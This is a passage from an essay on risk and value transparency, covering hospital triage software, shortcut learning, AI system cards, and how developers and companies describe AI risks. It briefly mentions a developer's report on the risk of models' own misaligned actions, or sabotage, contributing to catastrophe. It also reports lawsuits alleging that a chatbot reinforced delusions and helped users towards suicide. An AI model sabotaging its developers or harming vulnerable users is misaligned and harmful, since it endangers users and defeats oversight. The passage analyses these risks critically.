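*Retrospective value transparency* means explaining which values motivated or influenced the design. The hospital might say that it chose a low threshold because it considers a missed case at least 53 times as bad as a false alarm. *Prospective value transparency* means explaining how relying on the program could affect things people care about. The hospital might say that a patient with another illness will sometimes wait longer because the program has moved someone else ahead.

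The first kind works well when designers made a deliberate choice and can explain it, as when an employer trains hiring software to predict sales. It fails when the effects surprise them. The developers who used health costs to represent medical need could have explained their reasons honestly without mentioning the harm to Black patients. Programs also learn shortcuts that nobody intended, which a record of the designers' values would not reveal. One system for classifying skin lesions learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions beside one.

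Prospective transparency would cover such effects only after someone had discovered them, usually by testing the program on cases unlike its training data. The wording can also be ambiguous. A hospital that promises "fair" treatment may mean equal miss rates for old and young patients, while a patient may think it means first come, first served. Stating the miss rates and waiting times for each group avoids this ambiguity.

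No notice can list every choice in a design, so the hospital has to select the ones that matter most, which is another value judgment. It could post the main consequences on the wall and publish the rest for doctors, patient groups and auditors.

### What AI developers tell the public

AI developers often publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how the model was tested and its known risks. Some also write separate risk reports. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic called the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". This wording identifies the harm and doesn't promise absolute safety. But one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and the phrase doesn't specify what period the estimate covers.

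A developer could fairly object that nobody has the data to put a number on the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, and that inventing one would be worse than giving none. The trust experiments do not settle this, because their ranges described measurable things such as unemployment. A developer without a credible estimate can still state what evidence would change its conclusion and which safeguards the conclusion depends on.

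Test results are easier to report exactly, but they can mislead in the same way as the pill warning. Moonshot could truthfully have said that its filter for hacking material doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failures on hacking tasks, or that it cut the model's successes by about a tenth. Publishing both success rates, 90.5% without the filter and 81% with it, lets readers calculate either figure, though neither rate measures the remaining risk.

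According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They accuse OpenAI of presenting its chatbot ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped users towards suicide or violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

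These are allegations, and a single tragedy would not disprove a claim of relative safety. But a parent who hears that a product is safe for children may reasonably expect more than a low average risk. Whether OpenAI misled people depends on what it told them, how they understood it and what the company knew. Its protections could be "industry-leading" whether serious harm is rare or common, because the term only compares them with those of competitors.

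### Needless fear and easy excuses

Fuller information might have reassured women during the pill scare, even though the scare seems to support those who object that candour frightens the public needlessly. The warning emphasised a doubling of clot risk but omitted the comparison women most needed, that pregnancy carried twice the clot risk of the newer pill. Denying risk outright can also backfire. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* cites research suggesting that people are more likely to mistrust claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty.

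Hansson adds that fear can be rational even when it exceeds what the experts' figures would justify. For an outsider, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Not every fear is reasonable, but this gives experts a reason to explain how they could be mistaken instead of repeating the estimate.

Disclosing uncertainty can still do harm. In the Norwegian and American trials, people who learned about the uncertainty in the evidence were less willing to wear glasses as protection against COVID-19. If glasses work, some of these people would catch infections they could have avoided. A health authority that only wants people to wear glasses therefore has a reason to hide its doubts, but people need to know about those doubts to decide for themselves whether glasses are worth the trouble.

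The opposite worry is that admitting risk gives careless organisations an excuse. "No system is perfectly safe" is true of every hospital, whatever precautions it has taken, so it is no defence of any of them. ISO/IEC rule out one version of the excuse by insisting that information for users must not replace safer design or protective devices. The X-ray notice could also mention a precaution the hospital rejected, such as "Checking the waiting room every 15 minutes would require another nurse on each shift, and we decided not to pay for one." Patients who disagree would then know what to ask the hospital to change.
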